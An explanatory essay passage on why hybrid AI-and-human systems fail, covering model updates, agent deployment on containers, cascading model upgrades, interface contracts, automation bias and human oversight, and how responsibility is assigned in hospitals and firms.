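A developer can also shift the scores by updating the model while the machines stay the same. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran two versions of another commercial model on 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations. The newer version gave the top score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. This was a net gain, as 58 cancers rose to a score of 10 and 11 fell below it. A clinic that sends only the top scores for extra reading would send more of these cancers after the update, but it would no longer send those 11. In three of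 the 11, both radiologists had rated the mammogram as suspicious. Among the 200 interval cancers, 23 rose to the top score and 24 dropped out of it.

*Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (2026) describes the same effect in general terms. An updated module that is no worse on average can still reverse individual decisions further down the pipeline, and comparing averages will not reveal these reversals.

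### Agents on platforms that treat programs as disposable

Developers often package AI agents in containers, which hold a program and everything it needs to run. A platform such as Docker can start, stop or replace a container at any moment. Docker tells developers in its documentation to keep nothing valuable inside one. LangGraph, a popular toolkit for building agents, is built on almost the opposite assumption. Its agents carry conversations from one request to the next and may wait indefinitely for a person to approve an action.

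Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak (2026), in *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget*, compared the two sides' documentation and identified 14 obligations that a deployer must meet for both to function. They call these operational contracts. For example, an agent's saved information must outlive its container, and the platform must allow enough time for a shutdown.

Shutdown timing is a plain example of these clashes. LangGraph's production server allows running work up to 180 seconds to finish after it receives a stop signal. Docker, by default, kills the program ten seconds after sending that signal. All eight deployments of the server that the researchers could check had kept the ten-second default.

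They examined 433 open-source agent systems, and at least one contract applied to 327 of them.

- Of 265 systems that need to keep information between requests, 99 (37.4%) lose it when the program restarts and 110 (41.5%) lose it when the platform replaces the container.
- Of 56 systems that pause for a person's approval, 23 lose the paused work on a restart.
- Of 61 systems that run agents in the background, 54 have no means of resuming interrupted work.
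- Of 22 systems that rent outside computing resources or create temporary workspaces, 14 can leave them running after a kill.

These figures come from reading code and settings. To check whether the faults were real, the researchers recorded their predictions, then ran 12 of the systems and restarted, replaced, stopped or killed them. Of the 16 failures they predicted, 14 occurred. All seven systems that they expected to pass and were able to score did pass.

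Both wrong predictions concerned one system, whose ready-made software contained protections missing from its published code. So an unwritten arrangement can protect a system as well as break it, and an engineer who replaces that software could unknowingly remove the protection.

This is the best evidence for the view because the researchers named the assumptions before the failures occurred, whereas anyone can name a broken assumption after an accident.

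One of the contracts concerns actions that must happen only once. Suppose an agent pays invoices.

1. The agent begins a step in which it reads an invoice, sends the payment and records the step as finished.
2. The payment goes out.
3. Before the agent can record this, the platform begins an update and signals the container to stop. Ten seconds later it kills the program.
4. The platform starts a new container. LangGraph loads the last saved state, in which the step is unfinished.
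5. The agent runs the step again from the beginning and pays the invoice a second time.

Docker and LangGraph have both behaved as documented, and LangGraph's documentation warns that resuming work may repeat a step. The invoice is an invented example, but in the tests two interrupted systems resumed 10 to 221 seconds later and repeated the model call they had already made. A third could not resume, and when the researchers resent its request, it repeated every model call it had made before it was killed.

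The usual fix is to attach a unique key to each action so that the receiving system can detect and ignore repeats. Mastouri and colleagues found five projects that had added such keys. But developers often fix only their own side of an interface. Of 13 fixes for the shutdown problem, 11 changed the agent to finish its work before closing but left the platform's ten-second limit in place.

The study covers one toolkit and public projects, so companies' private systems may do better or worse. The trained model does not cause these failures, since a long-running program without AI would lose its work in the same way.

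### Why a better model can make the next one worse

When one model feeds another, a mismatch can arise because the second was trained on the first's outputs before the first was changed. Wu and colleagues call an upgrade a "self-defeating improvement" if it makes a downstream model perform worse even after that downstream model is retrained.

They explain it by splitting the downstream model's avoidable error into three parts. Take four error rates, from lowest to highest:

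- *E*₀, the lowest that any system could achieve
- *E*₁, the lowest that any downstream model could achieve with what the upstream model sends it
- *E*₂, the lowest that the chosen type of downstream model could achieve with that input
- *E*₃, the error of the model that the engineers actually trained.

Then

*E*₃ − *E*₀ = (*E*₁ − *E*₀) + (*E*₂ − *E*₁) + (*E*₃ − *E*₂).

The first bracketed term, the upstream error, grows when the new upstream model discards information the downstream model needs. For example, a model that becomes better at telling cats from dogs may start to represent all dogs alike, which makes its output useless to a second model that identifies breeds.

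The second bracket is the approximation error. If the downstream model can only separate two groups with a straight line, this error can grow when more accurate input places the groups so that only a curve would separate them. The third bracket is the estimation error, which grows if the improved input needs a more complicated rule and there are too few examples to learn it from.

When two upstream models feed the same downstream model, their mistakes may cancel out, in which case correcting one exposes the other. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* contains an example from image captioning. The first component wrongly listed a computer in a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. When people corrected the list, the caption got worse, because the language component assigned a low probability to a bear in glasses and generated a caption about a person instead.

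Wu and colleagues tested the idea on a system of the kind a self-driving car might use. Two cameras photograph a street side by side. One model estimates the disparity, which is how far each point shifts between the two pictures, and a fixed formula converts it to distance:

distance = camera constant ÷ disparity.

Two detectors then use the distances to find cars and pedestrians. The researchers trained one version of the disparity model to reduce errors in distance and another to reduce errors in disparity. The second had a lower average disparity error, 1.21 against 1.28. They retrained both detectors on the second version's output. The table gives average precision, a score out of 100 that rises with correct detections and falls with false ones.

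| Retrained detector | With the original disparity model | With the improved one |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, first design | 39.91 | 38.75 |
| Cars, second design | 33.64 | 32.78 |
| Pedestrians, first design | 34.42 | 27.64 |
| Pedestrians, second design | 43.02 | 43.10 |

Car detection got worse because of an upstream error in the distance estimates. Distance is calculated by dividing a camera constant by disparity, so the same error in disparity changes the distance more for far objects than for near ones. With a constant of 400 (an invented figure), an object 10 metres away has a disparity of 40. If the model estimates 39, the calculated distance is 10.3 metres. An object 80 metres away has a disparity of 5, and an estimate of 4 puts it at 100 metres. A model trained on disparity treats the two errors as equal. It became more accurate on near objects and less accurate on distant ones, and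 most cars in the pictures were distant.

The pedestrian test counted only people within 20 metres, where the disparity model had improved, so the detector should have improved too. But its training pictures included people much further away, whose outlines had become noisier. After retraining on nearby pedestrians only, both detector designs scored higher with the improved disparity model than with the original. The first scored 34.20 against 30.53, and the second 46.14 against 44.10. The first design's gain only returned it to its starting level.

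Repairing this system required knowledge from both sides of the interface. The disparity team would have needed to know that the car detector depends on distant objects, and the pedestrian team would have needed to know that the new model was less accurate beyond 20 metres. Neither fact shows up in the disparity model's test score.

### Writing the assumptions down

On this view, the remedy is an interface contract, which lists what a component needs from its neighbours, what it provides in return, and what should happen when either fails. For Mia, the contract might have specified the mammography machine, its software version and the expected range of monthly recalls, and required two human readers after any upgrade until someone had checked the threshold.

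Engineers can turn some of these clauses into automatic tests. Lewis and colleagues propose machine-readable descriptions of each part of a system and sketch a tool that would use them to report when live data diverges from the training data. A contract should also include the reasons for its clauses. *Integrating Safety into System Engineering* recommends recording why engineers made each design decision, so that whoever changes the system later can tell which decisions depend on the part they are changing.

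Software with AI inside it rarely meets this standard. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 496 places in 40 open-source agent systems where a program hands part of its logic to a language model. The program made some check both before and after the call in 82% of these places, but only 5.3% met every requirement the researchers thought the job demanded.

STORM, a research assistant program, has one of the faulty checks. It prompts a model to answer "Yes." or "No." to whether a user's topic is appropriate, and rejects the topic only if the reply begins with "No". It therefore approves the topic if the model writes "no" in lower case or declines to answer. The programmer assumed that the model would follow the format exactly, as an ordinary function would.

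Weng and colleagues applied a strict standard. AI agents derived the requirements from a description of each task without seeing the code, and human reviewers checked the results. Of 1,697 unmet requirements, 114 could lead to serious trouble, such as an unauthorised action or a loss of service. These 114 amounted to 60 distinct faults. The researchers were able to trigger 38 of them, and a small change to the code stopped all 38.

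Contracts can also screen upgrades before they go live. In an experiment in *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), compatibility checks blocked 18 of 24 faulty new component versions and let through all 18 good ones. However, the researchers had planted the kinds of fault that the checks were designed to measure, such as a changed interface or a drop in performance, and a real upgrade may go wrong in a way that nobody has thought to measure.

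The main objection to listing assumptions as a remedy is that nobody can list an assumption they do not know they are making. *ECM Contracts* (2026), which proposes contracts for robots, accepts that they catch only failures foreseeable from declared assumptions, and that writing the contracts takes extra work. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* goes further and says that some systems are now too complex for designers to anticipate every interaction.

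The objection is weak against the container failures, because both time limits were in public documentation and a deployer who read the two pages together would have found the clash. It is much stronger in the Grampian case. The researchers knew of no differences between the five machines when they began, and even fitting a threshold to local images did not show them that the software version mattered. They learned this only from the jump in recalls, so a contract could have included a clause about it only for the next hospital.

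A system can also fail when every clause of its contracts holds. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) argues that interface contracts and deliberate fault tests remain essential for AI agents, but that passing them at each boundary does not show that a whole run will go well. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that a specification for a learned component records what its users assume and intend, but is not itself a guarantee. The contract for Mia could state an expected recall rate, but somebody would still have to count the recalls each month and know what to do when the number tripled.

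## The view that the fault lies in the work left to people

Suppose the hospital does appoint someone to count Mia's recalls. The numbers look normal for two years, and each month the person pays them a little less attention. Then a technician upgrades a machine and the recalls triple, but the person skims past the figure or can't remember what to do about it. Specialists in human factors, who study how people work with machines, would blame the job, which requires someone to watch for a rare event and respond well the first time it happens.

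In the classic account of this problem, *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) drew on industrial plants and aircraft cockpits to argue that automating a process can add to its human operators' problems instead of removing them.

### What automation leaves behind

Bainbridge wrote that a designer who considers operators unreliable will try to eliminate them, but will still leave them the tasks that nobody knows how to automate. Operators end up with an arbitrary collection of jobs and little support for doing them. Their jobs usually include watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

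Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new level of output in a few smooth steps, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. After years of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner, and may not know whether a fluctuation in the readings comes from a fault or from a clumsy correction. Yet people usually take over because something has gone wrong, and the operator then needs to be more skilled and less busy than average.

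Knowledge of the process fades too, because people learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on staff who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. The chemical industry may soon lose many of its experienced people, as the consultancy Deloitte expects about 20% of the industry's workforce to retire by 2030, according to Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control*.

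Watching is no easier, because even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. The safety driver in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had this kind of job. An alarm can replace the watcher, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't guarantee attention either, since "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

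A company often installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so the operator can't check each decision as it happens. The operator can only judge whether a decision looks acceptable. Bainbridge was writing about computers that followed explicit rules, which an engineer could at least examine afterwards. A trained model usually has no such rules.

Handoffs between AI and people can fail in three ways, each with its own cause:

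- A person accepts a wrong output.
- A person takes over too late, or without knowing what has been happening.
- The AI leaves more work than the remaining staff can do.

### Accepting a wrong output

Checking an output takes time, and if the AI is usually right, the check usually finds nothing, so people learn to check less. When an output is wrong, it looks just like the correct ones before it.

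*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested how well clinicians resist wrong AI predictions. The researchers recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician read short descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, with test results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. The clinicians judged two cases alone and six with a model's predictions. For three of the six, the researchers had deliberately biased the model. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over.

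Half of the clinicians also saw an explanation, a heatmap showing which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on. Clinicians working alone were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how much the AI changed that figure, in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered about two of the 11 points lost to the biased models, a gain small enough to be due to chance. They should have made the bias easy to spot. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that some heatmaps highlighted plainly irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The reason, according to Sarah Jabbour, is that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate.

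The figures give a rough idea of how much bias a hospital could tolerate. If a share *b* of cases comes with a biased prediction and no heatmap, then

average change in accuracy = 2.9 × (1 − *b*) − 11.3 × *b*.

This falls to zero when *b* is 2.9 ÷ 14.2, or about 20%. A model biased only against the very old could therefore help in a hospital with few such patients and do harm in one where they make up a third of admissions. The calculation assumes that clinicians would behave at work as they did in the survey, where no patient was at risk and half of the predictions they saw were biased. With real patients, they might check predictions more carefully or have less time to check them.

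People also reject good outputs. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite evidence that clinicians accept fewer alerts as the alerts repeat, and that doctors performing colonoscopies respond less to a computer's prompts as the procedures go on. Brian Ashcraft, an engineer at the chemical company Dow, told Chemical Processing that a plant operator who can't explain what an AI adviser is doing is "obligated to turn it off". Bainbridge described an early experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators kept making the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

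So telling staff to trust the AI less would only replace one error with another. They need a way to recognize which outputs to doubt, and the Kenyan clinical officers apparently had none, since they followed harmful advice more often than helpful advice.

### Taking over too late

Before plants were automated, operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has only been watching an automated plant lacks much of that feel when an alarm sounds, and has to act on whatever the screen shows.

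An automatic system can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a cooling pipe slowly clogs. The controller opens a valve to 40%, then 60%, then 90%, and the temperature on the screen stays normal for weeks. Once the valve is fully open, the temperature climbs and the alarm sounds. The operator then has minutes to diagnose a fault that took weeks to develop, and the easiest remedy, opening the valve further, is no longer available. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, and to watch for unusual movements in the variables they adjust.

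One operator told Dave Strobhar, a human-factors engineer, that advanced process control "makes good operators better and bad operators worse". This software adjusts a plant's settings to keep it running efficiently. Strobhar told Chemical Processing about two operators who ran the same type of unit under it. When a belt broke on a cooling fan, one of them realised that the software would respond to the rising temperature by cutting the flow of raw material. He adjusted the software to hold the flow steady during the repair, and the unit was back to normal within 20 minutes. The other saw the flow drop after an equipment failure and could say only that the software had done it.

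Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, measured the effect of an AI adviser in a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms, some irrelevant. Their 48 volunteers were mostly students, many taking master's degrees in chemical engineering. All faced the same three faults, but 23 worked from on-screen procedures and 25 had an AI that diagnosed faults and recommended actions.

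The AI group took the first corrective step in 61% less time when a pressure control failed and in 76% less time when a nitrogen supply failed. The remaining fault needed a repair outside the control room, and the AI's first suggestion did not solve it. The AI group was 38% faster on that fault, but the difference could have been due to chance.

The researchers also interrupted the volunteers to ask about the state of the plant and what would happen next. The AI group did significantly worse on these questions, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how they rated their own awareness after each scenario. If that holds in real plants, a supervisor won't learn much by asking operators whether they are keeping up.

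Mietkiewicz and colleagues offer only weak evidence for their claim that the AI reduced workload. Scores for overall workload, mental demand and effort did not differ significantly between the groups. Frustration fell, and heart rates were slightly lower, though the heart rate result was borderline.

The experiment shows a loss of awareness but not its consequences, because the AI kept working throughout. To test a late takeover, researchers would have to switch the AI off in the middle of a fault and see which group coped better. They would also need experienced operators, who might lose less awareness than students or, if Bainbridge is right, might have more skill to lose. Mietkiewicz and colleagues recommend using the AI when time is short and the ordinary procedures otherwise, so that operators keep learning how the plant behaves.

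### More work than the remaining staff can do

The fraud desk ran out of reviewers because the new model flagged more cases. An organisation can create the same shortage by cutting staff when AI takes over part of the work. The risk is greatest when the AI handles the easy cases, because the number of cases left to people then falls faster than the amount of work they have to do.

Suppose that a call centre receives 1,000 calls a day: 600 simple ones that take three minutes each and 400 difficult ones that take eight. Staff need

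600 × 3 + 400 × 8 = 5,000 minutes a day.

A voice bot now deals with 500 of the simple calls. Staff take half as many calls as before, but they still need

100 × 3 + 400 × 8 = 3,500 minutes.

The average call has lengthened from five minutes to seven. A manager who halves the staff because calls have halved has 2,500 minutes of staff time for 3,500 minutes of work. If customers then call 20% more often and the bot still handles the same share, the work rises to 4,200 minutes.

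Commonwealth Bank of Australia made a similar mistake in 2025. In July it told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 roles, including 45 that it planned to replace with an AI voice bot on its customer enquiry line, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles* gives the bank's estimate that AI had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. That is about nine calls per working day for each of the 45 roles, which seems few for a full-time job unless the calls were long.

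The union disputed the estimate and took the bank to Australia's workplace tribunal. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* says that calls were rising, and that managers were offering overtime and having team leaders answer the phones. In August the bank reversed the cuts and apologised. It told Information Age, in *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*, that its assessment of the 45 roles "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". According to the union, managers admitted that they had not properly considered that the increase in calls would last for months.

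Both sides could be right about the calls, because a bot can take 2,000 calls a week while customers make 3,000 more. The union says the bank refused to be open about its call volumes, so outsiders can't tell whether they are. Neither party has said that the bot caused the increase. The bank's estimate of how many people it would still need was wrong.

The bank caught its mistake within weeks, when most of the 45 could still choose to stay. Later corrections are harder, because experienced staff will have left. Information Age notes that the payments company Klarna and IBM also rehired staff after replacing people with AI. Its later report, *Companies now rehiring jobs they cut for AI* (2026), says employers are finding that human judgement remains critical in many roles.

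### AI note-taking in hospitals

Hospitals are adopting ambient voice technology, which listens to a consultation and drafts the notes so that the clinician can attend to the patient instead of the keyboard. Clinicians now have to check these drafts dozens of times a week. Speech typically becomes part of the record in five steps.

1. A microphone picks up the conversation.
2. Software turns the speech into text.
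3. Software turns the text into a structured note, letter or summary.
4. The clinician reads the draft, corrects it and approves it.
5. Other staff use the approved record to treat the patient.

An error can enter at any of the first three steps. The microphone may miss a quiet remark about an allergy, the transcript may turn "fifteen" milligrams into "fifty", or the summary may attribute a brother's disease to the patient. The clinician is the only person who can catch all of these errors, and has little to check the draft against except memory. After a morning of consultations, it is hard to remember which patient said what. Omissions are harder to notice than false statements, because a note that leaves out an allergy still reads normally.

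Listening to the whole recording would be a fuller check, but it would take as long as the consultation and cancel the time saved. The pharmacist or family doctor who reads the approved draft wasn't in the room, and may assume that the clinician chose every word when the clinician may only have skimmed it.

England's health safety investigator, HSSIB, has opened an inquiry into the technology in adult acute hospitals. Its *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* explains that adoption is accelerating before anyone fully understands the safety implications, and that published work has concentrated on efficiency. HSSIB also doubts that existing ways of reporting AI incidents are mature enough to reveal new risks. It will examine how the technology has harmed or might harm patients, and who is accountable for its safety, and expects to report in summer 2027. Until then, the weak points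 in the checking step are a reasonable inference from how the tools work, and how often errors reach patients is still unknown.

### What incident reports show

Device manufacturers, hospitals and patients report problems with medical devices to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis of 266 such reports, dated January 2015 to October 2021, on 25 devices that use machine learning. Of these reports, 16% described actual harm. The analysts separated problems with the device from problems with how people used it.

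| Main problem | Reports | Reports that described harm |
|---|---|---|
| The device | 248 (93%) | 33 (13% of 248) |
| How people used it | 18 (7%) | 10 (56% of 18) |

Reports of use problems were about four times as likely to describe harm. In one case, a person planning radiotherapy at home on a small laptop moved the target with an accidental click. A later review missed the change, and the patient received the first treatment in the wrong place. In five other cases, people having heart attacks got a "normal" reading from a home heart monitor. The monitor was built to detect irregular rhythms and could not detect a heart attack, but at least one person put off seeking help because of the reading.

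These figures support the human-factors view less than they seem to. Device problems still account for 33 of the 43 reports of harm. Most device problems had little to do with AI. Of all 266 reports, 82% concerned problems capturing data, usually because of a mechanical fault, and 184 involved a single model of mammography machine. Incorrect processing by the algorithm was the main problem in only 25 reports. People may also report a slip mostly when it hurts somebody, but report a machine breakdown whether or not it does. That alone could produce much of the fourfold difference.

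Device faults are also hard to separate from user errors. Manufacturers submitted 241 of the 266 reports, and they have an interest in blaming users. User errors can also be recorded as malfunctions. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* describes a blood-sugar monitor with 231 reported malfunctions, many of which the reports attributed to user error. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counts 489 adverse events across 36 devices: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. None of these counts gives a rate of harm, because nobody knows how many times people used these devices without trouble.

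### Whether training and better design can fix it

Many engineers would accept most of this but reply that people need better training and clearer screens. Explanations are the most heavily studied design remedy, and the results are discouraging. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw explanations. The gain from adding explanations was not statistically significant.

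In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors chose drug doses for simulated cases. The AI's suggestions changed what they prescribed, but adding a simple explanation had no further effect. The doctors' opinions of the explanations did not predict how much influence the explanations had on them, so a hospital can't choose a design by asking staff which one they find useful.

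*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found that explanations did improve accuracy, but all the advice in that study was correct. An explanation that makes people more willing to follow advice will seem helpful in such a test, but could do harm when the advice is wrong. A fair test has to include wrong advice, as the study of 457 clinicians did.

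Industrial suppliers are trying to make advice easier to trace. AVA, an adviser from the software company AspenTech, ranks possible actions and links each to the simulation that produced it. Dow has tried AVA, and Ashcraft thinks it may help newer engineers most, because veterans can often reach the same conclusions faster. But newer engineers are also the least able to recognise a bad recommendation, and Ashcraft worries they will act on advice without finding out why the plant is underperforming.

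Other designs aim to make people think before they accept the AI's output. Martin (2026), in *CommBank research warns against blind trust in AI*, reports research by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Commonwealth Bank, the bank that reversed its job cuts. The research found that "beneficial friction", which slows staff down at certain points, helps them avoid relying too much on AI. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite withholding some of the AI's recommendations as a way to reduce automation bias. Both approaches give up some of the speed that AI was supposed to bring.

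Training makes sense, but it has always had limits. Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator where that is impractical. A simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so operators also need to practise general strategies for solving problems. According to Sebin and Karaman Sebin, how much skill clinicians lose by working with AI, and therefore how much practice they need, is still poorly measured.

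No amount of training can enable a person to watch a quiet screen for eight hours or respond to a failure that unfolds in a few seconds. Training also can't give the call centre another 1,000 minutes a day. Bainbridge argued that very fast failures need a reliable automatic response, and that if engineers can't build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the plant.

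*The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticises the human-factors field for treating variation in how people work as a liability to eliminate or control. It argues that few of the field's usual remedies would work without that variation. For example, Strobhar's first operator kept the unit running by departing from what the software would have done. A company that trains everyone to follow the AI's procedure exactly may avoid some mistakes but lose the person who knows when to override it.

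Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch it to manual. She took this as a sign of how much the operators valued their skill. Running the plant by hand also gave them the kind of practice she recommended. She suggested that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. A company that bought AI to save on staff may find that expense hard to justify.

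## The view that the fault lies in unassigned responsibility

When a company replaces part of an older system with AI, nobody may be responsible for arguing for the training budget. The developer is responsible for the model, the IT department for the installation, a manager for staffing levels and the operator for the shift. Each can do good work while nobody manages the risks of combining the parts. On this view, most faults in a hybrid pipeline last as long as they do because nobody is assigned to find them.

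In Our Health Partnership's *Between Innovation and Integrity* (2025), a member of the UK's national commission on AI in healthcare asked whether the developer, the deployer or the doctor is responsible when a system learns or adapts. The answer depends partly on what "responsibility" means.

### Four senses of responsibility

- A task is a piece of work that a person or organisation has to do, such as installing an upgrade.
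- A duty of care is a wider obligation to protect people from harm. A doctor owes it to a patient whether or not it appears on any list of tasks.
- Legal liability means having to pay compensation, obey a court order or accept punishment.
- Blame is the judgement that someone acted badly.

A technician who upgrades a mammography machine exactly as the manual describes has done the task, and deserves no blame if the number of patients an AI model flags for recall then triples. A manufacturer may have to pay damages for a defective product even if it took all reasonable care. A hospital that tells its staff that safety is everyone's responsibility gives them all a duty but does not assign anyone a specific task.

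Ryan, Porter and colleagues, a group of safety engineers and lawyers at the University of York, try to make these distinctions usable in *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*. They group tasks and duties of care together as "role responsibility". They add causal responsibility, which means only having helped to bring something about, and hold that an AI system can have no other kind. They use answerability instead of blame, because staff report more mistakes when they do not expect punishment. People are answerable for a decision if it is fair to ask them to justify it, and a good justification may clear them.

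### Modelling a diabetes predictor

The York method has two passes. In the first, a safety engineer draws a diagram of every actor, which may be a person, an institution or an AI system, and links each one to its tasks and to the data, guidelines or warnings it uses. Each link that assigns responsibility shows that an actor is responsible, in a stated sense, for a decision, an action or an omission. Other links show, for example, who is subordinate to whom. In the second pass, the engineer marks each item with a way it could fail, such as "late", "insufficient" or "opposite". The engineer then works out who would be a cause of any resulting harm, who would have to answer for it and who might be liable.

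Ryan and colleagues applied this to a model, still in development, for patients with type 2 diabetes. It predicts whether a patient has a high or low risk of a complication, such as a heart attack, in the next six months. A clinician sees the prediction during a consultation and can disregard it.

The training data came from records that many clinics had collected over years. Less deprived patients had about 20 times as many records as more deprived patients. About 15% of the values were missing for the more deprived group, compared with about 5% for the others. The model may therefore be less accurate for more deprived patients.

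| Item in the diagram | Who has it | How it could fail | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping patient records | Staff at many clinics | Only partly done | Skewed training data, with no one person to answer for it |
| Compensating for bias (a task the researchers added) | Developer | Only partly done | Developer has to justify what bias remains |
| Training and testing the model | Developer | Insufficient | Developer has to justify the result |
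| Prediction | The model | Opposite of the truth | The model is a cause, but can't answer for anything |
| Diagnosis and treatment | Clinician | Incorrect | Clinician has to answer, and may be liable |

The gap is in the first row. Clinic staff were responsible for keeping records good enough to treat patients. The developer then used those records to train a model, but nobody was responsible for collecting data fit for that purpose. Questioning individual staff would achieve little, since each missed blood test makes almost no difference to the database, even though many together do.

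Ryan and colleagues close part of the gap by giving the developer the new task of compensating for bias, because the developer has the skills to estimate missing values. Some bias will remain. The diagram shows that if the model labels a high-risk patient as low-risk and the clinician agrees, the clinician has to answer for an error that began in other people's records.

Clinicians may also have to justify their decision whether they follow a wrong prediction or override a correct one. Telling them that the model is less reliable for deprived patients would at least give them grounds to disagree with its predictions.

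The team already knew about the missing data, so the example is better evidence that the method can organise a known problem than that it can find an unknown one. No one can prove, either, that a particular wrong prediction came from gaps in the training records. Ryan and colleagues say the method still needs a trial on a real safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use.

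*What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, lists three ways an assignment can fail: nobody has the task, two people have it, or nobody has told the person who has it. The first could easily happen in a live service like Grampian's. The technician would install version 1.8 and Kheiron would set the threshold, but perhaps nobody would have the task of telling Kheiron about version 1.8.

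### Blame and the nearest operator

Ryan and colleagues use the term "liability sink" for a clinician who absorbs the blame for an AI system's errors. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish made a similar argument in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the nearest human operator in an automated system takes the blame for a failure, even with little control over what happened, and that this protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples included the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. In both, the automation had left the operators with a confusing situation, and public accounts then focused on the operators' mistakes.

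A few famous accidents can show that this happens, but not how often. Operators also sometimes fail to do things they could have done, and an account that always excused them would hide this. The party that is blamed can also differ from the one that pays. After the Tempe collision, the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment, while Uber avoided criminal liability but settled the family's civil claim.

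Ryan and colleagues reject the view, held by some philosophers, that gaps in responsibility can be good because they spare people unfair blame. They argue that if nobody has to explain an accident, nobody learns from it, and the person nearest to the next one may still get the blame.

### Safety officers in English hospitals

England is a useful test of this view because the law there already assigns much of the safety work. Two standards, mandatory under the Health and Social Care Act 2012, cover digital technology in the National Health Service (NHS). DCB0129 requires the manufacturer to keep a hazard log and write a safety case, and DCB0160 requires the same of the organisation that uses the product. A clinician called the clinical safety officer oversees the work.

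Researchers sent freedom-of-information requests to 239 hospital trusts and integrated care boards, the bodies that plan local services. In February and March 2025, 211 of them responded. They had 14,848 digital technologies in use, of which 70% had no documented safety assurance and only 17% had full assurance.

*Unfit for the future?*, a later paper by the same researchers published by BMJ Group in August 2026, looked for the reasons. It analysed the comments in organisations' replies and unpublished figures on safety officers' hours from 163 of those organisations. It found four causes that reinforced one another: staff understood the standards poorly, organisations lacked systems for overseeing safety, the checks themselves did not work well, and managers treated the safety officer's job as an extra duty for someone already busy.

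The average organisation had the equivalent of one full-time safety officer. With about 70 technologies per organisation and 220 working days a year, that allows roughly three days annually for each technology. The true figure is probably lower, because the comments suggested that most officers did the work alongside other duties. In 11 organisations the role belonged to a senior leader, such as the chief nurse, who had authority but little time. Another 22 could not say how much time anyone spent on the standards.

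Some organisations did not know which technologies they had. Thirty-seven claimed legal exemptions from the request, and the most common reason was the cost and time of answering, often because they had no central register.

These figures cover all digital technology and do not show how much of it was AI. They also measure missing documents, and a product without a safety case may still be safe. The written comments were short, and the researchers could not ask follow-up questions. But the survey does show that most of a task can remain undone even when the law assigns it to hundreds of organisations.

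### Risk that arrives with a purchase or an upgrade

HSSIB, the health safety investigator also looking into AI note-taking, examined how hospitals buy and update prescribing software, which records the drugs a patient should get and has had. The software is conventional, not AI, so the investigation is evidence about how hospitals manage changes to digital systems, not about how trained models behave.

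HSSIB's *Electronic prescribing and medicines administration* found that responsibility slipped at several points.

Before a sale, manufacturers assess their own products against the safety standards to join an official list of suppliers. Nobody checks their answers, yet buyers tend to assume a listed product is safe. Some manufacturers refuse to show their safety documents until the hospital has signed the contract, and by then, one safety officer said, the hospital has no leverage.

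During installation, hospitals adapt the software to their own wards. Several manufacturers said that their responsibility for safety ended at that point and that the hospital then took on the risk. In civil aviation, by contrast, the manufacturer must approve every change to safety-critical software, including changes to its settings.

In an earlier case, a hospital altered its adult prescribing system for use with children without clearly understanding the hazards this created. A four-year-old girl, Felicity, received ten times the intended dose of a blood-thinning drug on five occasions over one weekend. A scan then showed a new bleed in her brain.

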